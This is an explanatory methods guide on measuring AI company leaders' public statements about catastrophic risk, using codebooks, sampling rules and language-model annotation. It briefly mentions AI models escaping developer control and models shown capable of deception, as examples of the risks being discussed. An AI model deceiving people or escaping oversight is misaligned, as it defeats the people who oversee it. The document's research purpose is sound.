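# Coding AI executives' statements about AI risk with text-as-data methods and language models

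## What is being measured when an executive talks about AI risk

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies often discuss whether the technology might cause a catastrophe, in interviews, essays and testimony. A researcher can turn these statements into data by collecting them, dividing them into pieces, labelling each piece under written rules and adding up the labels into a score for each speaker. Political scientists have used this approach, which they call text-as-data, on party programmes and speeches for decades. The score describes what an executive says, and it is harder to tell whether it also describes what the executive thinks.

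### The speakers and the risk

The group of AI executives is small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that a 2025 state law on the most capable AI models applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, covers eight companies in its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), leaving out Microsoft and adding Elon Musk's xAI and three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The speakers are mostly chief executives, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. A study may add founders and chief scientists, or the heads of suppliers and investors, such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

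"Catastrophic risk" has no single meaning. California's law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the kinds of event covered, which include expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human involvement, and a model's escape from its developer's control. A 2026 expert study that MIT Sloan describes used a threshold of more than a million deaths.

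Executives often use "risk" in an even broader sense, combining several dangers. In October 2023, according to a collection of executives' remarks compiled by the journalist Lovely, Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The figure covered misuse by people and states, conflict among them, and society's failure to cope, as well as faults in the models themselves. Musk's "10-20% chance AI goes bad", which the Future of Life Institute quotes from a 2024 summit, looks like the same kind of number, but the wording doesn't show that it covers the same events.

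### Why label hundreds of statements

An executive with a long public record on AI risk has usually made both alarming and reassuring statements. In January 2023 Altman described his worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us"; later that year he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Amodei, who had given a probability of AI catastrophe in 2023, told an interviewer in November 2024 that he had never liked the phrase "p(doom)" (slang for that probability) and that the last thing anyone should want was to slow down. Lovely interprets both records as a retreat from earlier warnings. A reader less sympathetic to that interpretation could choose four other quotations that show no retreat.

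The choice of quotations matters because people draw strong conclusions from them. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that AI executives emphasize hypothetical dangers to draw attention away from present harms. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* objects that this account rests on the three best-known AI companies and neglects what other technology leaders have said. Many of them minimize the danger: Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. Coding cannot reveal a motive, but it can establish the facts that a theory of motive has to fit: who warns, how often, how strongly, and whether the warnings grow or fade as a company nears a stock market listing.

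The Future of Life Institute judges that Anthropic's leaders communicate extreme risks "regularly" and OpenAI's "sometimes", and lists a handful of quotations under each judgment. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) labelled 14 texts by AI executives sentence by sentence, but the labels measured excessive trust in technology and covered risk only through the way executives answer concerns about AI. The texts' stances varied widely and polarised after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Readers can dispute the label on a sentence much more easily than an overall impression.

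### The basic terms

Benoit (2020), in *Text as Data*, counts an analysis as text-as-data only if the analyst extracts features from the text into a structured form and then analyses those features instead of the text itself. In content analysis, people extract the features by reading each passage and assigning it a category from a scheme fixed in advance. The scheme is written down in a codebook, which contains the categories, definitions, rules and examples that coders follow. Benoit acknowledges that nobody can read a speech as a speech once it has been turned into a row of numbers. Analysts accept this loss because it lets them compare more text than they could hold in mind.

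A coding unit is the piece of text that receives one label. A coder could treat Amodei's 2023 answer as one unit or split it into a unit on faulty models, another on misuse, and so on. Smaller units preserve more of the distinctions a speaker makes, but the coder labels each one with less of its surrounding context.

A hedge is wording that weakens or conditions a claim. In an essay published in June 2026, Amodei began a sentence with "There may come a time, perhaps relatively soon", which contains three hedges ("may", "perhaps" and "relatively"). He went on to write that the most powerful systems might resemble nuclear materials and threaten humanity. The Washington Examiner column *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes the sentence and sums it up as "a prospective Armageddon". Someone who coded that summary instead of the original would record a prophecy, although Amodei described a possibility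 with no firm date.

### Salience, sentiment and stance

Three different quantities go by the loose name of "how much an executive talks about risk". Salience is how much of a speaker's text is about risk, whatever the speaker says of it. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of the text. Stance is the position the text takes on a stated proposition. Consider an invented sentence, and the proposition "AI might cause human extinction":

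> "This miserable extinction panic is a cruel hoax."

The whole sentence is about the risk, so its salience is as high as it can be. Its sentiment is strongly negative, and its stance flatly rejects the proposition. An analyst who took either risk words or a gloomy tone as a sign of worry would classify the speaker as one of the most worried people in the industry. If the sentence were changed to "I'm delighted that the extinction panic is over", the tone would become positive but the stance would stay roughly the same.

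The Financial Times counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, posts and articles from early 2026. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Amodei used 5 such words per 1,000, and OpenAI and Altman used 0.6. That is a large gap in salience, but the count doesn't measure stance. When Altman told lawmakers in 2025 that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous", he was talking about regulation in order to oppose it.

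Written assessments can also blur the line between salience and stance. The Future of Life Institute writes that Meta's leaders "rarely address" extreme risks, but also that they offer the strongest counter-narrative to those concerns among the major companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called existential fears "complete B.S." Someone who argues loudly against an idea is addressing it, and a study that scores salience and stance separately can record both the attention and the disagreement.

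### From private belief to coded score

For most uses stance is the quantity of interest, and usually because people hope to learn what the speaker believes. A coder never sees a belief. The path to a score runs through four stations:

private belief → expressed position → recorded text → coded score

Speakers adjust what they say to their audience, so an executive's expressed position (the view a statement conveys) can differ from their private belief. Benoit adds that people may be unaware of their own intentions or deceive themselves about them, so even a candid speaker can mislead. Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a dinner at which Musk warned Zuckerberg about superintelligence. By Metz's account, no one could quite tell whether Musk believed the warning or was posturing. Since people at the dinner could not tell, coders working from a transcript should not expect to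 determine whether a speaker is sincere.

The audience's influence on what executives say about risk also has no fixed direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Amodei called for binding regulation and Altman proposed an international body with power to slow development, days apart, while both companies were filing to sell shares to the public. Warnings might help a company by making its product seem powerful or by inviting rules that hamper rivals, but they can also hurt it. According to Ars Technica, critics accused Anthropic of helping to provoke the US government's ban on foreign access to its newest models. An analyst therefore cannot correct for exaggeration by discounting every warning by the same amount.

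Records of what executives say can also be altered or lost. The Future of Life Institute quotes Altman as saying in 2015, "I think", that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of" bring the world to an end. What appears to be the same remark in Lovely's collection omits "I think" and "sort of", two of the four hedges. Editors can change the meaning as well as the wording. In a 2023 television interview, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said one downside was that humanity might lose control of the technology, and the reporter's voice-over then narrowed this to control over disinformation and fake images. Some records are taken down. At OpenAI's request, the company Humanloop removed its summary of a conversation with Altman.

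The score a statement receives depends on who codes it. In February 2023 Nadella said that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem". One coder will read this as acknowledging the danger, another as acknowledging it only conditionally before moving on to reassurance. Benoit notes that even trained experts have agreed poorly when they tried to reproduce existing labels for party manifestos. *Treating words as data with error* (Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov, 2009) distinguishes the errors that arise when a text is written, divided into units and coded. Error arises in the writing because even a speaker with perfectly settled views would choose somewhat different words on another day.

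Collecting more statements reduces accidental errors of that kind, but it doesn't reduce a slant that the speaker adopts for an audience, because every new statement to that audience has the same slant. Pérez-Urbina therefore warns against treating the scores in that study as objective measures of anyone's beliefs. The same caution applies to any score based on public statements unless outside evidence links the statements to the speaker's beliefs.

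### A language model as the coder

Coding used to require either people, who are slow, or word counts, which are crude. Researchers can now give the job to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. For each candidate token *i* it computes a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

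$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

To label a passage, the researcher gives the model the codebook, the passage and an instruction such as "answer accepts, unclear or rejects", and the model continues the text with one of those words. If the three labels had invented scores of 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens were ignored, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model would answer "accepts" most often. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, caution that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label. They also note that a model's behaviour reflects its developer's choices. This is a concern when the passage comes from the developer's own chief executive.

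### What carries over from political science

Text-as-data methods were developed to deal with a similar problem. Nobody can directly observe the positions of parties and politicians, but they produce a great deal of text. In the largest project of this kind, the Manifesto Project, trained annotators have labeled more than three million sentences from some 5,000 party manifestos. This took decades and cost millions of dollars, according to *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025). In *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) instead estimated parties' positions from the words alone, without having anyone read the texts. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, use the term text scaling for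 turning labels or words into a point on a line, such as left to right. *Text as Data in Economic Analysis* (Hassan et al., 2025) describes how economists analyze business speech as data too, using transcripts of companies' earnings calls to track economic shocks.

AI executives' positions on risk are harder to measure than political parties' positions. A manifesto study can cover hundreds of documents and compare its results with surveys of country specialists, as Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues did for 235 manifestos in 21 languages. With only eight or so AI companies, one leader who talks a lot can shift any average. Legislators also vote, which gives the analyst a second record of their positions. The closest equivalent for executives is signing a public statement. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed one on extinction risk from AI, but a petition records only support, and a missing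 name might mean disagreement, caution or a missed invitation.

Benoit also argues that a legislator's speech can be more sincere than a vote, because the party disciplines the vote. That argument is weaker for a chief executive, whose speech is what investors, customers and regulators watch. A closer precedent may be a 1951 study that Benoit describes, in which Leites and colleagues compared the articles that members of the Soviet Politburo published for Stalin's 70th birthday. The Politburo members were also few and guarded, and each knew that rivals would search the text for signals. The differences in their wording were still informative, partly about ideology and partly about manoeuvring over the succession.

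A study of AI executives would produce a table like the one below, in which all the numbers are invented. Scores run from −2 (dismisses catastrophic risk) to +2 (treats it as grave and likely). The ± figure is the 95% margin of error, and the number in brackets is how many statements were coded.

| Speaker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 ± 0.3 (120) | +1.1 ± 0.3 (140) | +0.6 ± 0.4 (70) |
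| B | −0.2 ± 0.5 (40) | −0.5 ± 0.6 (30) | −0.7 ± 0.6 (28) |
| C | +0.9 ± 0.9 (9) | no statements | +0.3 ± 1.0 (7) |

The margins of error help readers tell a real difference between two positions from measurement error, which is why Laver and colleagues wanted them. If the errors are independent, the margin on a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Speaker A's score fell by 0.8 between 2023 and 2025, which is more than the margin of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Speaker B's score fell by 0.5 with a margin of about 0.8, so that change could be noise. These margins cover random variation in wording and coding, but not any slant that a speaker adopts for the audience. Speaker C's empty cell has to stay empty, because a zero would record a moderate opinion where the speaker may only have been told to keep quiet. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, for example, rarely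 speaks in public, and Beijing has told the company not to deal with the media without approval.

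## Collecting the statements

A speaker's score is an average over the statements the researcher chooses to collect. Two teams could apply the same codebook correctly and still score Altman differently because one collected his Senate testimony and the other his blog posts. The safest approach is to write down which people, years and venues to include before anyone sees a score.

### People and texts

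Pérez-Urbina wrote down the selection rules, so a reader can see how each one affected the final corpus (the collection of texts that a study analyses). The study covers the chief executives and chief technology officers of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, which in March 2025 were Microsoft (39%), Amazon (19%), Google (15%), OpenAI (9%) and Anthropic (4%). It adds the same two officers at Nvidia, and the managing partners of large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. It also includes Zuckerberg and Musk individually because of their public profiles. The full list has 19 people, 14 executives and five investors.

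Market share is an odd basis for choosing whose statements about AI risk to study. It gives Microsoft and Amazon three places each and Anthropic one, and it leaves out Chinese developers and chief scientists. A study of risk would probably do better to start from the companies that build the most capable models. Adding people by name is a more serious problem, because a researcher who includes Musk for being famous on the subject of AI is selecting on what the study measures.

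To be eligible, a text had to be a book chapter, opinion piece or blog post of at least 750 words, dating from 2017 or later, about the effects of AI or technology on society. Pérez-Urbina left out tweets as too short for close reading, and speech as long, vague and hard to interpret without the gestures. The search found 32 texts, too many for one person to analyse in depth, so the next step ranked the authors by an engagement score:

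$$E = \frac{w' + d'}{2}$$

Here *w′* is the logarithm of the author's total word count and *d′* is the number of separate publication dates, each rescaled so that the lowest author gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Only authors who scored above 0.5 stayed in the pool. In an invented pool where authors range from 2,000 to 32,000 words and from 2 to 8 dates, someone with 8,000 words on six dates scores (0.50 + 0.67)/2 = 0.58 and stays. Someone with twice as many words, 16,000, but only three dates scores (0.75 + 0.17)/2 = 0.46 and drops out.

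Seven of the original 19 authors remained, and Pérez-Urbina kept two texts from each, preferring texts of different types, then texts about AI specifically, then longer ones. Keeping an equal number stops prolific authors from dominating the results. But as Pérez-Urbina acknowledges, two texts per author are too few to tell whether someone changed their mind or was addressing a different audience. The cut also raised the share of investors from five of 19 to three of seven, an effect the selection rules don't address.

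The rules on length and format had already excluded Hassabis and Musk, two of the most outspoken people in the industry on risk, because neither had published an eligible text. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, and it quotes Musk telling senators in 2023 that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". Hassabis has since published an essay that would qualify. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes an American standards body for advanced models and is well over the 750-word minimum. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman and Amodei also published detailed positions within the same five weeks. The same selection rules would therefore produce a different corpus today.

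### Years

Pérez-Urbina's collection starts in 2017 because the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared that year. A study of catastrophic risk that also started there would miss much of the early record. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. Lovely quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and a 2016 interview in which Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Without the 2015 post, Altman's 2023 warnings might look like a response to ChatGPT's success.

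The end date also affects which statements a study includes. Amodei published a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how well things could go with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". In January 2026 he published another, which a headline listed in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* describes as a 20,000-word essay on how AI "will test" humanity. A study that stopped collecting in December 2025 would include the hopeful essay but not the worried one.

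Statements also cluster around events. Frontier Voices, an online archive of remarks by AI leaders, lists 41 items for February 2026. Nine of them concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and at least eleven concern India, where the leaders were attending a summit. A sample from that month alone would make Amodei seem preoccupied with autonomous weapons and Hassabis with Indian science. Sampling evenly over the year reduces this problem, and so does comparing speakers only within the same weeks.

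### Venues

An executive may make a statement about risk only because an interviewer asked about it. In February 2023, Nadella said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" after a CBS interviewer asked whether AI might go wrong in a way that was "lights out for humanity". Four months later, a WIRED interviewer asked only whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would come. Nadella replied that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental tasks). Neither answer is clearly the sincere one. The salience of risk in a speaker's interviews depends heavily on the interviewer, so salience is a fairer measure when the speaker raised the subject unprompted.

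An essay's author chooses the subject, so silence about risk is more informative in an essay than in an interview. But staff may draft or edit the text, and a hedge may come from a lawyer. Essays also omit details that a reporter can draw out. Hassabis's essay gives no date for setting up the standards body. In an interview the day the essay appeared, reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body working "before year-end". A coder who read only the essay would rate his urgency lower.

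Executives who testify speak under oath to people who can write laws. Lovely notes that when senators asked Altman a question in May 2023 like the one he had answered with "lights out" in January, he did not mention extinction. One pair of answers can't show that the oath made the difference, but it's a good reason to compare testimony only with other testimony. Only publicly traded companies hold earnings calls, so including calls from 2023 to 2025 would add many hours of Nadella, Huang, Pichai and Zuckerberg answering analysts' questions about revenue, and nothing from Altman or Amodei. This would lower the measured salience of risk for those four executives alone.

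Social media posts often make no sense without the thing they respond to. After Hassabis published his proposal, Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", but a coder cannot tell what stance on catastrophe that implies without reading the proposal. Leaked memos to employees may be franker than speeches, but somebody chose to leak them and had little reason to pass on dull ones. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Amodei had apologised for a leaked memo calling OpenAI's staff "gullible".

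Journalists also select what to quote. In his essay, Hassabis says "I'm confident" that people can address AI's technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space", and adds that at present they aren't doing so. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported his complaint about time and space but left out his confidence. Nothing in the report is false, but a corpus of such quotations would make Hassabis sound gloomier than his essay does. The titles of video clips are more slanted still. One clip of Amodei in the Frontier Voices archive is titled "You Have No Idea What's Coming in 6 Months", although its summary gives his guess for the arrival of AGI as one to two years. Alarm draws viewers, but the slant is not always towards it. The CBS voice-over, for example, played down Pichai's worry. In either case, the remedy is to find and code the whole interview.

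### Sampling or taking everything

Sampling has no benefit for a speaker with only nine statements in a year. Altman or Amodei may have made more statements than people can code. In that case, a random sample works well if the researcher draws it separately within each venue and quarter, so that a busy month or a favourite podcast doesn't dominate the sample.

Collecting every statement also lets long documents dominate a speaker's score. Suppose a speaker has one 20,000-word essay and 40 interview answers of 150 words each. If every word counts equally, the essay supplies 77% of the score. Averaging within each document and then across documents gives the essay the same weight as any other document. Neither weighting is correct in general, so the researcher should pick one beforehand and report whether the other changes the ranking.

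Researchers also need to remove duplicates. Three items in the February 2026 archive contain Amodei's statement that he is 90% confident of AGI-level systems within about ten years, and they look like cuts from the same interview. Counting them separately would triple the weight of an answer he may have given only once.

### Silence as missing data

The dataset would contain very little from Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, describes two interviews, from May 2023 and July 2024, as the fullest public record of his views. In July 2026, a transcript surfaced of a closed meeting with investors that May. DeepSeek did not confirm it, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a newspaper report, cites an institutional investor in DeepSeek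 that vouched for the contents.

A leaked transcript of nearly four hours of talk could fill Liang's row, but its wording is uncertain. The Chinese business site Huxiu warns in its copy, 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), that speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI tidied it, nobody marked who was speaking, and the site had no recording to check it against. Edited versions also differ in words that matter for coding hedges. In the version by 李 and 温, Liang describes a future model that can do "almost" everything humans can and builds its own successor. 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, which rearranges the talk into 118 numbered points, omits the "almost". That version also mentions the "biggest risk", which a keyword search would flag, but the risk is that DeepSeek's staff might leave. A careful study could code the transcript, mark it as leaked and unconfirmed, and report results with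 and without it.

For the years in which Liang said nothing, there is no score to enter, and leaving him out of the average is not neutral. Let $y_i$ be leader *i*'s expressed position if they were to speak, and $r_i$ the probability that they do. The average over those who speak is then approximately

$$\bar{y} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, y)}{\bar{r}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the true average for all the leaders, $\bar{r}$ is the average probability of speaking, and the covariance is positive when worried people are more likely to talk. Invented numbers show the size of the problem. Four leaders hold a position of +1 and speak with probability 0.9, and four hold −1 and speak with probability 0.3. The true average is 0, but the covariance is 0.3 and the average probability is 0.6, so the speakers' average comes out near +0.5. More statements from the talkative ones would not shrink that error.

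If Liang is quiet only because Beijing told his company to be, his absence makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it. If he is quiet because the subject bores him, or because he finds it alarming and bad for business, the average is biased. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows which explanation is true, but a researcher can still give a range. On the scale from −2 to +2, suppose that seven of eight leaders average +0.5 and one is silent. The average for all eight then lies between +0.19 and +0.69, depending on the silent leader's position. If three leaders are silent and the other five still average +0.5, it lies between −0.44 and +1.06, so even its sign is uncertain.

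Treating silence as a position is worse. Pérez-Urbina notes that 18 of the 19 people did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked companies to pause the training of the most powerful models, and concludes that they diverged from the safety-minded view then dominant. But the 18 include Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, an extinction warning published two months later. Lovely handles absence better by recording that the Google co-founder Sergey Brin seems to have made no public statement on existential risk, so later users know that somebody looked for one.

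### Ready-made collections

Researchers can start with two existing collections. Frontier Voices' *What the people building frontier AI actually said* describes an archive of interviews, blog posts, testimony, tweets and podcasts by people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which users can filter by person, source type and date. Lovely's compilation is much smaller and covers leaders at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, whom the archive mostly omits. It keeps many of the interviewers' questions, which is rare and valuable. But Lovely gathered the quotations while arguing that most big technology companies play down the danger, and some entries are second-hand, such as the dismissive views on extinction that unnamed sources attribute to Google co-founder Larry Page. Both collections are useful for finding statements but unsuitable for calculating averages.

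The archive's listings give short summaries, which cannot replace transcripts. In one summary, Amodei claims that "we are near the end of exponential AI progress", which by itself sounds like a forecast of a slowdown, but the rest of the sentence describes him as 90% confident that AI will soon match a "country of geniuses". The archive's profile of him, Frontier Voices' *Dario Amodei*, is labeled "AI-generated" and lists "safety commitments that bend under competitive pressure" among his recurring themes. This is a judgment of Amodei, and a coder could not recover what he said from it.

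Summaries can drop hedges even when they get the gist right. For example, one attached to a copy of Obsolete's essay lists Microsoft's head, Nadella, among those who "consistently dismiss or minimize" concerns about extinction, which doesn't reflect his "real problem" remark. Hedges are much of what a study of risk statements codes, so a summary that drops them loses much of the data. If a language model wrote the summary, a model that codes it is also partly scoring another model's wording.

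### Leaders and their companies

Company documents are easier to collect than executives' remarks and are easily mixed in with them. An archive page on AI alignment, Frontier Voices' *Alignment*, moves from what Amodei and Clark have said to Google DeepMind's official safety framework as if all of it were the same kind of evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind's leaders and Musk talk about extreme risks, but the official communications of Google DeepMind and xAI rarely or never do. Coding company documents as executives' statements would therefore wrongly place these leaders, who are among the more vocal, among the quietest.

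For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. They left out texts by individual authors, which might not reflect the institution's position. The resulting 75 documents comprised 38 updates, 28 perspective pieces and nine help or research pages. Their main finding is that the companies spread responsibility widely but stay vague about who is accountable for harm. This finding concerns institutions and does not score individual executives. The search engine's ranking also affected which documents they read, so the 75 are not a random sample of what the companies publish. Wei, Moulange and colleagues assembled a similar collection more quickly for *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, with nine person-hours of screening.

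Some texts could be treated as either the leader's or the company's, such as the statements about the Pentagon that Anthropic published under Amodei's name. A workable rule is to count a text as the leader's if the leader is its named author, wherever it appears, and to mark any that the company published so that an analyst can exclude them later. Pérez-Urbina also accepted posts on corporate blogs.

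### What to record

Most of these problems are manageable if each statement keeps its history. The date should be the day the person spoke, which secondary sources often get wrong: the Future of Life Institute's list gives 2024 as the year of a Guardian article on Hassabis from October 2023, and of an Observer article on a summit held in February 2025. In a study of change over time, either error would put a statement in the wrong column. A good event transcript, such as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, names the speaker and the presider and marks who is talking. For a television interview the researcher has to assemble the record by hand. Nadella's answer to CBS would look like this:

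| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker and role | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft |
| Date | February 2023 (exact day to be added) |
| Venue | *CBS Mornings*, television interview |
| Audience | General public |
| Prompting question | Whether AI going wrong in a "lights out" way is a real concern, and what "we" are doing about it |
| Statement | The whole answer, word for word, including the part about keeping humans in charge |
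| Context | The interviewer first names Musk and Altman among those who have raised the danger; Nadella nods |
| Source | Transcript in Lovely's compilation, sent in by a reader; not yet compared with the recording |

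## Writing a codebook for hedged statements

An executive can warn and reassure in the same sentence, so coders need written rules for labelling such sentences. A study of AI risk can borrow several of the Manifesto Project's rules for coding party programmes, but not the most basic one, that each piece of text gets a single category.

### How the Manifesto Project codes a programme

The Manifesto Project assumes that an election programme commits the whole party. *Manifesto Project Dataset* (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024) describes programmes as the only authoritative policy statements that parties make. Coders first divide each programme into quasi-sentences, which *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) defines as sets of words that each express exactly one political idea and end, at the latest, at a full stop. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" is one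 sentence but two quasi-sentences. So is "Because we want freedom, we need strong military forces", since the party is declaring two goals. A promise to ban chemical weapons, refuse cruise missiles and start talks on removing nuclear bases counts as three, though all concern disarmament.

The coder then gives each quasi-sentence one of 56 categories, such as "Military: positive" or "Welfare State Expansion", or marks it as uncodable. When a specific policy and a social group both fit, Volkens's rule is to choose the policy, so a promise of more social security for workers goes under welfare rather than labour groups. Coders read the whole paragraph before they label its first sentence, and they write down every decision that the handbook doesn't cover. They label what the text states and leave out what they think it may lead to.

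To place a party between left and right, analysts count 13 of the categories as left and another 13 as right. If *R* is the number of right quasi-sentences, *L* the number of left ones and *O* the number of all others, the score is

$$\text{left-right score} = \frac{R - L}{R + L + O}$$

It runs from −1 to +1, although in practice nearly every programme falls between −0.5 and +0.5.

Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, object to the *O* in the denominator. A programme of 200 sentences, with 100 on the right and none on the left, scores 0.5. If the party adds 50 sentences on unrelated subjects, the score drops to 0.4, as if the party had moved left. Dividing by *R* + *L* alone removes this problem, but then a party with no right sentences gets the same extreme score whether it has five left sentences or 500.

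Lowe and colleagues propose the logarithm of a ratio instead:

$$\theta = \log\frac{R + 0.5}{L + 0.5}$$

Their reasoning is that readers notice proportions. If a party had 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, a 21st sentence against it would barely register, but a fifth sentence against would matter if the party had only ten for and four against. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the score finite when one side is empty. They measure the importance of the subject separately, as the logarithm of (*R* + *L* + 1)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of sentences. The 95% margin on the position is roughly

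$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{R + 0.5} + \frac{1}{L + 0.5}}$$

For AI risk, *R* could be the number of units in which a speaker accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe, and *L* the number in which the speaker rejects it. In an invented example, a speaker accepts it in 12 units and rejects it in four, both in a 40-unit interview and in a 200-unit product launch. The manifesto formula gives 0.20 for the interview and 0.04 for the launch. The log-ratio gives 1.02 for both, while importance falls from −0.86 to −2.47, so the speaker's view is the same and only the attention differs. The margin on 1.02 is ±1.08, so with only 16 relevant units, even a three-to-one ratio is hard to distinguish from an even split.

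A score of zero on this scale means equal counts of warnings and reassurances, and Lowe and colleagues caution against treating zero as the political centre. If most AI executives reassure more than they warn, an executive who scores zero is more worried than most.

### What carries over to AI risk

When coding AI executives' statements, it also makes sense to read the surrounding text, write down tie-break rules and refuse to guess at implications. The log-ratio is useful here too, because AI leaders vary so much in how often they discuss risk.

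Party conventions usually ratify a programme, and Volkens tells coders to skip any introductory remarks by the party leader because the convention hasn't ratified them. A study of AI executives, however, relies almost entirely on leaders' remarks, so its results describe individuals, whose wording can change from one interview to the next.

The original manifesto score also depends on a theory that parties mostly endorse the same goals and differ in which ones they emphasize. No party campaigns for corruption, so counting how often a party attacks it is a reasonable measure of the party's policy on it. But AI executives disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility, so counting how often they mention it doesn't measure their positions on it.

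A coder who splits sentences wherever the idea changes could separate "if we build it badly" from the danger that follows, leaving an unqualified warning and a fragment with little to code. A better unit for hedged statements is one claim about risk together with everything that qualifies it, even if that takes three sentences.

Hedged units can also drop out of the score. When Golub and Padó trained models to sort manifesto sentences into left, right and other, "other" dominated the training data, and the models mislabelled more than 30% of the left and right sentences. The resulting party scores had the correct sign but were too close to zero. Human coders who label every hard-to-classify sentence "unclear" would make the same mistake, and such sentences make up a large part of the record on AI risk.

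### Why one label fails

At the World Economic Forum meeting in Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, asked Amodei and Hassabis whether they saw the danger of an "all-powerful malign AI" differently now that models had proved capable of deception. Amodei replied that he had always been concerned about such risks, but was also sceptical of "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that people can do nothing or that doom is the most likely outcome. He said that people could address the risk if they worked together, and could learn through science to control what they were building. But he warned that if "we build them poorly", if "we're all racing" and going too fast for guardrails, then "I think there is risk of something going wrong".

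Suppose a codebook offers only "concerned" and "not concerned". One coder picks "concerned" because Amodei uses the word himself and ends on a danger. Another picks "not concerned" because Amodei rejects doom and says people can solve the problem. Both have good reasons, so a third coder breaking the tie would have to ignore half of his answer. Choosing "concerned" would also group Amodei with Musk, who told senators there was "some chance" of AI killing everyone and attached no condition.

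The label fails because hedges weaken different parts of a claim. Words such as "may", "probably" and "some chance" weaken its likelihood. Vague wording such as "something going wrong" leaves its severity unspecified. An "if" clause makes the claim depend on a condition, and a phrase such as "some people worry" attributes it to somebody else. A coder who only counts hedges would treat all of these as the same. Some hedges hardly weaken a claim. Amodei says "I think" six times in this answer, so the phrase is probably a habit of speech.

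A codebook can give each kind of hedge its own field. The table shows one possible design, with Amodei's answer entered in the last column.

| Field | What the coder may enter | Amodei at Davos |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in words | Rules it out, possible, more likely than not, or not stated; plus the exact phrase | Possible: "there is risk" |
| Stated percentage | The number or range, the event and the period; otherwise blank | Blank |
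| Severity | Limited harm, mass harm, threat to civilization or survival, or not stated | Not stated |
| Conditions | Each condition, and whether the speaker treats it as open or already met | Poor building, racing, no guardrails; status disputed |
| Whose view | The speaker's own, or another person's that the speaker accepts, rejects or merely reports | His own; he also reports and rejects "doomerism" |
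| Response proposed | Technical work, rules or cooperation, slower development, reassurance alone, or none; several allowed | Technical work; cooperation |
| Type of threat | Misuse, loss of control, conflict, or several at once | Loss of control |

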